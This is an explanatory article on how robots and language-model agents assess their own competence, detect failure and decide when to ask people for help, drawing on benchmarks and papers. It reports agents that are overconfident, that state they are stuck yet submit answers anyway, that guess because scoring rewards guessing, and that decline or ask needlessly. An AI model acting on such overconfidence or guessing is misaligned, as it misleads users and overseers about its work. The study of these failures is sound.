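The method also takes a lot of work. The checkers and the prediction needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot. A smaller set of checkers that covered only the sensors was nearly as useful and took much less work, though Gautam and colleagues don't expect that to hold for every robot.

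People can write a checker only for an assumption they have thought of and know how to test. The team knew that the system assumed the camera was in the right place and pointing the right way, but left this unchecked because testing it was too difficult. If someone knocked the camera, other checkers might still detect an inconsistent map, since one broken assumption often triggers several checkers, but the supervisor would not see that the camera had caused the problem.

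### Predicting the outcome with a world model

A broken assumption matters to the supervisor only if it changes the result, and a robot with a worn wheel may still finish its patrol on time. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot therefore simulates the rest of its task. The paper argues that assumption tracking describes only the robot's current state and doesn't predict whether the task will succeed. That is true of the checkers alone, but Gautam and colleagues' full method does predict this.

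The simulation requires a *world model*, which is a model of the robot and its surroundings. The robot runs the task in this model several times and compares the results with a target chosen by the user. The score depends on how far the results fall above or below the target:

*U* = sum of (outcome − target + 1) × probability, for outcomes that meet the target

*L* = sum of (target − outcome) × probability, for outcomes that fall short

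score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ln(*U* ÷ *L*))) = *U* ÷ (*U* + *L*)

Suppose a delivery robot has a target of three deliveries. Its world model predicts one delivery with probability 0.1, two with 0.2, three with 0.4 and four with 0.3:

*U* = 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0

*L* = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4

score = 1.0 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71

Conlon and colleagues label a score from 0.6 to 0.75 "good confidence" and anything higher "very good confidence", so this robot would report good confidence.

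The formula in their article omits the logarithm ("ln" above), apparently by mistake. *U* ÷ *L* can never be negative, so without the logarithm the score could never fall below 0.5. A robot that was certain to make only one delivery would score 0.5, or "fair confidence", instead of 0, and the robot in the example would score 0.92 instead of 0.71. The software can't have used the formula as printed, because the article describes a scale that runs down to 0 and its experiments include scores near 0. The original version by Israelsen and colleagues includes the logarithm. The formula in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) has the same omission, so it can't reach the lower half of its scale.

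Even with the logarithm, the score isn't a probability of success. In the example, the chance of at least three deliveries is 0.70, which is close to the score of 0.71 only by coincidence. If every run that missed the target ended with one delivery, the chance would still be 0.70, but the score would drop to 0.63.

The "+ 1" in the formula gives the robot some credit for just meeting the target, but it also makes the score depend on the units. Suppose the target is to finish within 60 seconds, and half the simulated runs take 50 seconds and half take 70. The score is 0.52, or "fair", if time is measured in seconds, but 0.88, or "very good", if it is measured in minutes. Israelsen and colleagues' version has no "+ 1", so it avoids this problem. A builder who uses the newer formula for anything but whole-number counts should settle on the units before choosing the labels.

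### Rerunning the prediction only when needed

A prediction made before the task may soon be out of date, but simulating the whole task every second would take too much computing. Conlon and colleagues use a much quicker test, the *surprise index*, to decide when to run the simulation again:

surprise index = total predicted probability of all results less likely than the one observed

The index is close to 1 when the observation matches the model's prediction and close to 0 when the observation is very unlikely under the model. For example, the model might predict that the robot will be 12 metres down the corridor after a minute, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 11.5 metres, the index is 0.62. If it is at 10 metres, the index is 0.05, because only about 5% of predicted positions are further from 12 metres than that.

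The full procedure has four steps:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it several times, reports its score and stores the predicted positions for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction every second. It calculates the index separately for each coordinate and keeps the lowest value.
3. If that value is below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from where it is now, including any obstacles it has just detected. It then reports a new score and replaces the stored predictions.
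4. Otherwise, it carries on.

Conlon and colleagues tested the index in simulation and on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. In both cases the robot crossed rough ground that its world model included, crossed rough ground that the model left out, or met an obstacle that the model left out. The laboratory used sandbags for the rough ground and a cardboard box for the obstacle. The table gives the average index over 20 runs in each condition:

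| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell whenever the world differed from the model, though it fell less on the real robot. These figures are averages over the whole run, but the trigger depends on the index at each moment, so a run that averages 0.60 can include dips low enough to set it off.

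In simulation, the team also tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1. Higher thresholds made the robot rerun its prediction more often, which took more computing time but brought its scores closer to those from rerunning the prediction at every step. This comparison measures only the accuracy lost by rerunning the prediction less often, so it doesn't show how well the scores predicted actual success.

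A low threshold can still cause unnecessary reruns. Even with a perfect world model, each coordinate has a 5% chance of an index below 0.05 at any given check. With three independent coordinates, the chance that at least one triggers a rerun is 14%. In the threshold trials, the team kept the model's predictions from being overconfident by giving them a spread of at least 1 metre. That makes chance triggers rarer, but at a threshold of 0.05 the robot would have to be about 2 metres from its predicted position to trigger a rerun.

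Each check took 0.003 seconds, but each rerun took 46 seconds on average. The team left the rerun time out when it measured how long the robot spent driving. A robot 90 seconds from a stairwell would not have enough time, because a 46-second rerun, the 40 seconds the supervisor needs, and 5 seconds of braking add up to 91 seconds. The robot should stop while it runs the simulation, or alert the supervisor before starting it.

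Conlon and colleagues also demonstrated the whole procedure ten times on the real robot, with a threshold of 0.05. Each time, someone placed a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, reran its prediction and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching its goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor drove it around the box and gave back control. The robot then reran its prediction, reported "very good confidence" and finished the task.

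This shows that the parts work together, but the conditions were favourable. The supervisor was Conlon himself, and the box had markers that made it easy for the robot to recognise. An external camera system in the laboratory supplied accurate positions for the robot. The team had deliberately not given the robot the ability to drive around obstacles, so it needed help whenever its path was blocked.

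### What the prediction misses

What a robot monitors affects how early it can warn people. In the demonstration, the index fell because the robot had already stopped while its model predicted it would keep moving. For a robot approaching stairs, a warning based on a deviation in position could come too late.

A simulated robot in an earlier experiment avoided this delay by monitoring what lay ahead. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had the robot deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust. It compared the number of craters and dust patches in view with the number it expected, so it could reconsider its destination before reaching them. When the obstacles moved without warning, it made significantly more deliveries than a robot that assessed its chances only once, at the start. When nothing moved, the two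 did equally well. The robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, which a supervisor could use to judge that it no longer needed help.

Outcome prediction can't detect a problem that is missing from the world model and doesn't affect anything the robot monitors. Suppose smoke makes the inspection robot misread gauges but doesn't slow it down. Its position matches the prediction, so the index stays high and the last reported score still indicates that the patrol will succeed. To detect such errors, the makers would have to include the accuracy of readings in the world model and find something measurable, such as image contrast, that changes when accuracy falls.

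A low confidence score may also reflect an unfinished plan rather than a difficult task. Israelsen and colleagues describe a simulated delivery truck that correctly predicted a bad result. The cause was its planning software, which had not finished working out a good route, rather than the road network. They recommend reporting the quality of the plan alongside the predicted outcome. A supervisor who sees only "very bad confidence" might take over a robot that just needed a few more seconds to plan.

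### What DARPA's programme delivered

DARPA launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in January 2019. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), programme manager Jiangying Zhou described a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. The example sensibly gives each car's experience as well as its success rate.

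According to DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a published copy of the programme plan, four companies won contracts totalling $20.9 million to develop systems that could remember the conditions they had encountered, identify their own strategies and describe their competence in terms people could understand. The plan set aside three years for research and a fourth for demonstrations on military platforms.

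BAE Systems' first software release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not trained for, the company announced in Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a simulated robot that learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery ground and to take the shortest path on normal ground. The company's researchers could identify both strategies from the robot's routes alone.

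The most detailed figures come from Planer and Sierchio's simulated car, in the programme's second year. Their monitor identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network's performance. It predicted which strategy the network would use 90% of the time, or 100% when it could predict a mix of strategies. Its performance estimates scored 99% for fidelity with all available detail, but only 80% when the team summarised them as a few conditions. This drop is a problem because human partners usually need the summary.

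Planer and Sierchio also write that the monitor suggests an alternative when the network is more than 99% likely to fail. Taken literally, this means the car would drive on with a 90% chance of failure. They may have meant that the monitor suggests an alternative when the network is unlikely to meet a requirement of 99% success, which would be much safer.

These results show progress on parts of the problem, mostly in simulation. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its official programme page, *CAML*, describes only the programme's aims, as does DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office. Neither reports how well the planned demonstrations on military platforms went, or how often the systems missed a limit or gave a false warning.

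### Monitoring newer robots

The robots in these experiments had separate programs for mapping, planning and driving, which gave designers clear places to put checkers. Many newer robots use one large learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Designers can't list such a model's assumptions in the same way, so researchers now use monitors that learn from the model's behaviour.

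*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a monitor for robot arms on successful runs only, so no failures have to be collected. The monitor reduces the robot's observations and planned actions to a single score, and conformal prediction sets a threshold that changes over the course of the task. However, the guarantee from conformal prediction mainly limits false warnings. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a monitor on both successes and failures. It uses the internal features of the robot's model to estimate the likelihood of failure, including on tasks that were not in the monitor's training data. This is useful for a general-purpose robot because its makers can't collect failures for every task in advance.

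*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on robots that carry out people's requests, separates the question of whether a robot's model matches the world from whether the robot understood the request and whether its actions had the intended effects. A mathematical check can show that a plan is correct according to the robot's model, but the result is only as good as the model's assumptions, such as that the robot has identified the right objects. One of the dissertation's systems, PACTS, predicts which facts will become true as the robot acts, such as "the drawer is open". A monitor could compare these predictions with what the camera shows, much as the surprise index compares positions.

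A monitor also needs the right definition of success. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes whether a robot could do something from whether it should. In one of its examples, a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips by gripping too hard. A monitor that checks only whether the bag left the table would count this as a success. The same problem would arise if the inspection robot read every gauge correctly while blocking a fire exit.

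### Detectors have limits too

Every detector has limits of its own. Soot can coat the smoke meter and make its visibility readings wrong. An obstacle checker may fail in the same darkness as the robot's navigation, and a world model may leave out the stairs.

One response is to add a second detector that checks the first. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) did this for assumption tracking in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. Their software estimates whether the robot's prediction of success is correct, partly by measuring how much the current situation differs from the most similar ones in its records. This can show when the robot is relying on poor matches. But the second estimate also depends on past experience, so a new kind of fault could make both estimates wrong.

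Combining different methods helps only if they fail for different reasons, as with agents that check each other's work. Suppose the inspection robot has four monitors that all use the same camera. If a dirty lens blinds all four during 5% of failures, the combined system will miss at least that 5%. False warnings also add up. If each monitor gives one false warning in 500 patrols, the four together could give up to four, when the plant's limit is one.

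Testers should therefore find the conditions in which the detectors fail, as they do for the robot, by counting missed and false warnings separately in clear air, haze, smoke and glare. They should also run trials with a dirty lens, a blocked smoke meter and an outdated map. If all four monitors fail together when the lens is dirty, a second camera or a smoke meter on the corridor wall would help more than a fifth monitor using the same images.

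## Whether language-model agents stop or ask for help

A language-model agent has no smoke meter. When a company asks its agent to delete duplicate files except those the lawyers may need, no sensor shows that the request leaves out which lawsuit matters. The agent has to detect the gap from the request and the files it opens, and then do something about it. That takes three abilities:

- *estimating*, before it starts, how likely it is to succeed
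- *noticing*, midway, that the work is going wrong or that something is missing
- *acting* on the doubt by asking, declining or handing over

An agent can accurately estimate its chance of success and still not act on that estimate. It might say 40% when asked beforehand and then delete the files anyway, because nothing connects the estimate to the next step. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks but never for asking questions. If nobody asks for the estimate, it may not affect the work.

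### Getting a confidence score from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes one short reply and works with any model, but the stated confidence may be inflated or coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) compared their training method with an earlier one that teaches a model to state its confidence. The model trained with the earlier method gave only multiples of 10%, so no threshold could separate tasks with an 82% chance of success from those with an 88% chance.

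Another method uses the probabilities that the model calculates for each *token* (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Getting these takes almost no extra computation, though some developers don't show them to customers. They measure confidence in the wording as well as the content. If a model gives "delete the folder" and "remove the folder" 45% each, both probabilities are low even though the action itself has a probability of 90%. The combined probability of the thousands of tokens in a long task is close to zero whether or not the work is good.

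Comparing repeated answers avoids the wording problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one date would have looked like knowledge, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing. However, each repeat requires another run, and a model can make the same mistake every time. An agent that deletes files would also need a fresh copy of the drive for each attempt.

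Researchers can also *probe* a model by recording its internal activity and training a small program to predict from it whether the answer will be right. This requires access to the model's internals and examples of known successes and failures, and the probe may not work on new kinds of task. But internal activity can contain a warning that is missing from the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, register internally that a problem can't be solved but still fail to decline it.

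### Estimates before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their chance of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except in the Claude family, which seemed to be improving.

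Later models show the same bias. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models command-line tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before entering the first command. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two smaller models did so by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On harder tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. Overconfidence that grows with difficulty is worst near the limits of a model's competence, where people most need an accurate estimate.

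Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates of their own success. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, of which it could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After seeing some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts and began to make money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

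In that experiment, the models' weakness was in making the estimate, and they acted on it sensibly. But Barkan and colleagues told the models the payoffs and asked for the estimate along with the decision, while a user making an ordinary request to tidy a shared drive does neither.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, followed three models through 100 difficult coding tasks. A separate copy of the same model read the work at several points and estimated the chance of success:

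| | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the falling estimates don't show that the agents noticed trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes. At the 75% mark, discrimination between successes and failures was 0.64 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude, and the last two are barely better than guessing. A supervisor who stepped in whenever Claude's estimate dropped would have interrupted successful tasks at least as often as failing ones.

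Confidence then jumped once there was finished code to look at. In one case, the copy that saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The copy that saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave it 82%, but the code failed. Across all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

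Barkan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every step of 500 coding tasks and found a different pattern, with the Claude Sonnet models growing more overconfident as they worked. The two teams used different models and tasks, and only Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model do the judging, which may explain the disagreement. Neither team found that the estimates reliably warned of failure. In Barkan's experiment, only four of the ten models could tell success from failure significantly better at the end of a task than at the start.

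### How often agents ask

An agent that can't predict failure in general may still notice that a specific fact is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, which answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps. These are the results for database queries, where a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

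| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

In software engineering, every model's pass rate fell from between 67% and 85% to less than 10%. The test is severe because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task only about one time in seven. But in real work, too, a single unresolved gap can ruin the whole result.

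The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, so giving them the option to ask made little difference. Claude often did detect it, but in 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Better self-assessment would help the GPT models, while Claude mainly needed to act on the doubt it had already expressed.

Asking the agent to raise all its questions at the start would not solve this. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became visible only after the work began.

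Waiting has a cost too, which Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured by supplying missing information at fixed points in a task. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts, on their clearest set of results:

| | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
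| Missing goal (what to produce) | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Missing input (which data to use) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, while one that lacks the right data can often find it by exploring. The results from Gulati and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In coding tasks with a missing rule, supplying the rule after 90% of the work still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of the groups were also very small.

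They then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office-task sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking at that point might still help with a missing input, but it is far too late for a missing goal. Pan and colleagues list late escalation as a type of failure, and by that standard many of these questions would count as failures. Gulati and colleagues label GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems unfair because every task had something missing.

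Records of actual use show that agents do stop to ask. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to:

- offer a choice between approaches (35%)
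- gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- request missing passwords or access (12%)
- get approval before acting (11%)

None of these is a warning that Claude was likely to fail, although such warnings could be among the remaining 8%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in some of those cases Claude should probably have asked first. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that Claude itself classified the reasons. The records don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

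### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this behaviour to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". As in a school exam with no marks deducted, a guess can only help. If *q* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty for an error, then:

expected score for guessing = *q* − *L* × (1 − *q*)

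Declining scores 0, so guessing pays whenever *q* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*):

| Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

When a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a model with 20% confidence should still answer if wrong answers carry no penalty. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The same rule applies to actions. If a correct deletion saves the company one minute and a wrong one wastes 99 minutes, the agent should delete a file only when it has more than 99% confidence that the deletion is correct.

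Besides scoring, the first stage of training is a cause. Models learn at this stage by predicting text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern they could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but developers choose between models by scores that count declining as failure. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize tests of agents for giving full marks when an agent guesses a missing requirement by luck.

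In 2026 the team published a revised version in *Nature* with an experiment on this incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four models. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. These approximate percentages follow from the published scores:

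| | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When each error carries a penalty of 1, the safeguard raises every model's score. The scoring rule can therefore decide whether a developer adopts a safeguard, though this result doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from scoring.

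*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts Kalai's explanation, but its main criticism is that his analysis doesn't separate a model that lacks a fact from one that has learned not to admit it. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest response to each looks different.

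The effect of later training has been mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, outdated or based on false premises. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. That fits the scoring explanation if the training rewarded only correct final answers. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 makes significantly fewer such errors than earlier models, especially when reasoning, though it still makes them.

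Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows both the progress and the incentive problem. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every factual question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

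### Penalising confident errors

The easiest remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes this for models that a company uses but can't retrain. When Kalai and colleagues tried it with a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher than when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, the models declined more often, but all four still had negative scores and would have done better to decline every question. The method also depends on someone choosing a penalty, which users rarely do.

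Developers can build the penalty into training instead. An earlier team tried to train one model to meet any accuracy target given in its prompt, with larger penalties for higher targets, but the model's answers did not change with the target. In a later study, He and colleagues found that a standard step in the training method cancelled the penalty. The method has the model answer each question several times. The step then subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

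Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. The model therefore gets the same training signal whether the penalty is small or large. The size of the penalty affected the adjusted rewards only in groups that included a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and such groups were rare.

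He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, whose large penalties would otherwise have made training unstable. Their smaller model learned to respond to the target. When the target was raised from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the target.

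The method hardly helped on obscure facts. The larger model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as a model trained only to give right answers. It declined more questions, but its remaining answers were wrong about as often. A penalty can teach a model to decline more often, but if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the penalty won't give it that ability. The tests also used single questions, not long tasks with tools.

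*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a related method on agents, rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome of the task. In two simulated text worlds, the agent learned to predict early which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them. It didn't clearly learn to predict which attempts at the same task would fail, and results in a simulated web shop were inconclusive. The training would therefore help a company decide which jobs to give an agent that performs consistently on each task, but it would help much less if the agent's results varied between attempts.

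### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in its information and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, its questions were more relevant, it found more of the gaps, and it passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its performance on software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about missing information.

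The evidence is limited, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each field. Every task had at least three gaps, so the model may partly have learned that something is always missing. The reward also reflects a judgement about people's time. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question raises the agent's expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the agent gains by asking even if two of every three questions are useless. The simulated colleague sent the same short rejection to every useless question, but a busy supervisor might stop replying.

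### Using a second model as a checker

A company can also have another model review the work. In coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewers' estimates depended on their instructions. Reviewers told to judge whether the code was correct gave 72% of the failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success. That share fell to 45% when reviewers were told to look for bugs first. For a one-line fix that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, while a bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would discard the new data and estimated 25%.

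Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones, and still confidently approved nearly half of the failures. The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on good and bad code, so the company could get a better result by correcting the ordinary estimates with a formula. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on bad code than on good code, as they should, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

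Adding models from other developers and treating their agreement as confirmation may not help much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Agents that ask too much

Any of these remedies can make an agent ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing information, defines three kinds of excessive asking: repeating a question, asking about something the request already states, and asking many questions for little improvement. An agent can ask unnecessary questions and still miss most of the gaps. On the software tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 35% of the gaps, and about three in four of its questions were irrelevant.

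Declining too readily is also a fault. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, looks for cases in which a model replied "I don't know" to questions it could often answer correctly. It proposes making the reward for declining depend on how well the model does when it tries the question, because a flat reward would teach the model to decline questions it can answer.

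To measure both faults at once, Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps resolved (*recall*) with the share of questions that were relevant (*precision*):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has 80% recall but scores 14.5%. The formula thus stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. But it gives the same 48% to an agent with 60% recall and 40% precision, which asks too many useless questions, and to an agent with 40% recall and 60% precision, which misses too many gaps. A buyer needs to see both recall and precision, just as a plant needs separate limits for missed and false warnings.

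HiL-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent asks needless questions when a request is complete. A company should therefore include complete requests in its own trials and count each needless question as a false warning.

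## Deciding when to warn and what to do if nobody responds

To decide when a machine should interrupt people, its makers have to weigh the minute of someone's time that a needless question wastes against the harm that could follow if the machine doesn't ask, such as a company losing its files. They also have to consider how likely trouble is and how much a warning would help, and decide what the machine should do if nobody answers.

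### Setting the warning threshold

Suppose the inspection robot estimates that its next task will fail with probability *p*. A failure causes a loss *L*. A warning costs the supervisor *c*, whether or not anything is wrong, and a warned supervisor averts a share *a* of the failures. The expected costs are:

without a warning: *p* × *L*

with a warning: *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *a*)

Warning is cheaper when *p* × *L* × *a* is greater than *c*, so the rule is:

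warn when *p* > *c* ÷ (*L* × *a*)

Suppose a failure loses 50 minutes of work, a warned supervisor averts 80% of failures, and an interruption takes 1 minute. The robot should then warn when the probability of failure exceeds 1 ÷ (50 × 0.8), or 2.5%. This means it should call for help even when it is 97% sure of success, because a warning before a real failure saves 40 minutes on average, while a false warning wastes only 1.

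The threshold changes with the situation, as these invented values show:

| Situation | Loss | Share averted | Cost of interrupting | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Approaching the stairs | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125% |
| A mistake that is easy to undo | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Supervisor busy with another emergency | 50 | 0.8 | 10 | 25% |
| Only a few seconds left | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 20% |

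With only a few seconds left, the threshold for warning rises because the supervisor can no longer do much. The robot should then act by itself instead of relying on a warning.

A robot can sometimes wait for a clearer signal, but waiting leaves the supervisor less time to respond. In faint haze, for example, the robot might estimate a 10% chance of failure. Warning at once has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 50 × 0.8 − 1, or 3 minutes. Waiting ten seconds would show for certain whether the robot is going to fail, which rules out false warnings. But if a late warning averts only 40% of failures, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.1 × (50 × 0.4 − 1), or 1.9 minutes, so the robot should warn at once. If a late warning averts 70%, the expected benefit is 3.4 minutes and waiting is better.

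The rule depends on how accurately the robot estimates *p*. An agent as overconfident as those in *Blind Spots* could report a 1% risk of failure when the real risk was well above 10%. Makers should therefore correct the estimates against past results before they set a threshold.

The machine's makers also need to agree with the buyer on how to weigh false alarms against missed warnings. A maker that hears about every false alarm but pays for few of the accidents has a reason to set the warning threshold too high. Minutes are a poor measure of injuries, so where people could get hurt, the plant should decide how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one injury.

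### Why good detectors give mostly false warnings

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings when trouble is rare. If 1% of situations are beyond a robot's competence, and its detector catches 95% of those but also gives a false warning in 5% of the others, 10,000 situations divide like this:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond competence | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within competence | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

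Only 95 of the 590 warnings, or 16%, are true. The detector is wrong about a small share of ordinary situations, but these are 99 times as common as failures. Catching every failure would raise the share of true warnings only to 17%. To make half the warnings true, engineers would have to cut the false-warning rate from 5% to just under 1%.

Warnings can be worth having even when most of them are false. At the rates for an ordinary patrol, the plant would lose 5,000 minutes to the 100 failures if nobody received a warning. The detector's 95 true warnings save 3,800 of those minutes, and all 590 warnings together take up 590, so the plant gains 3,210 minutes.

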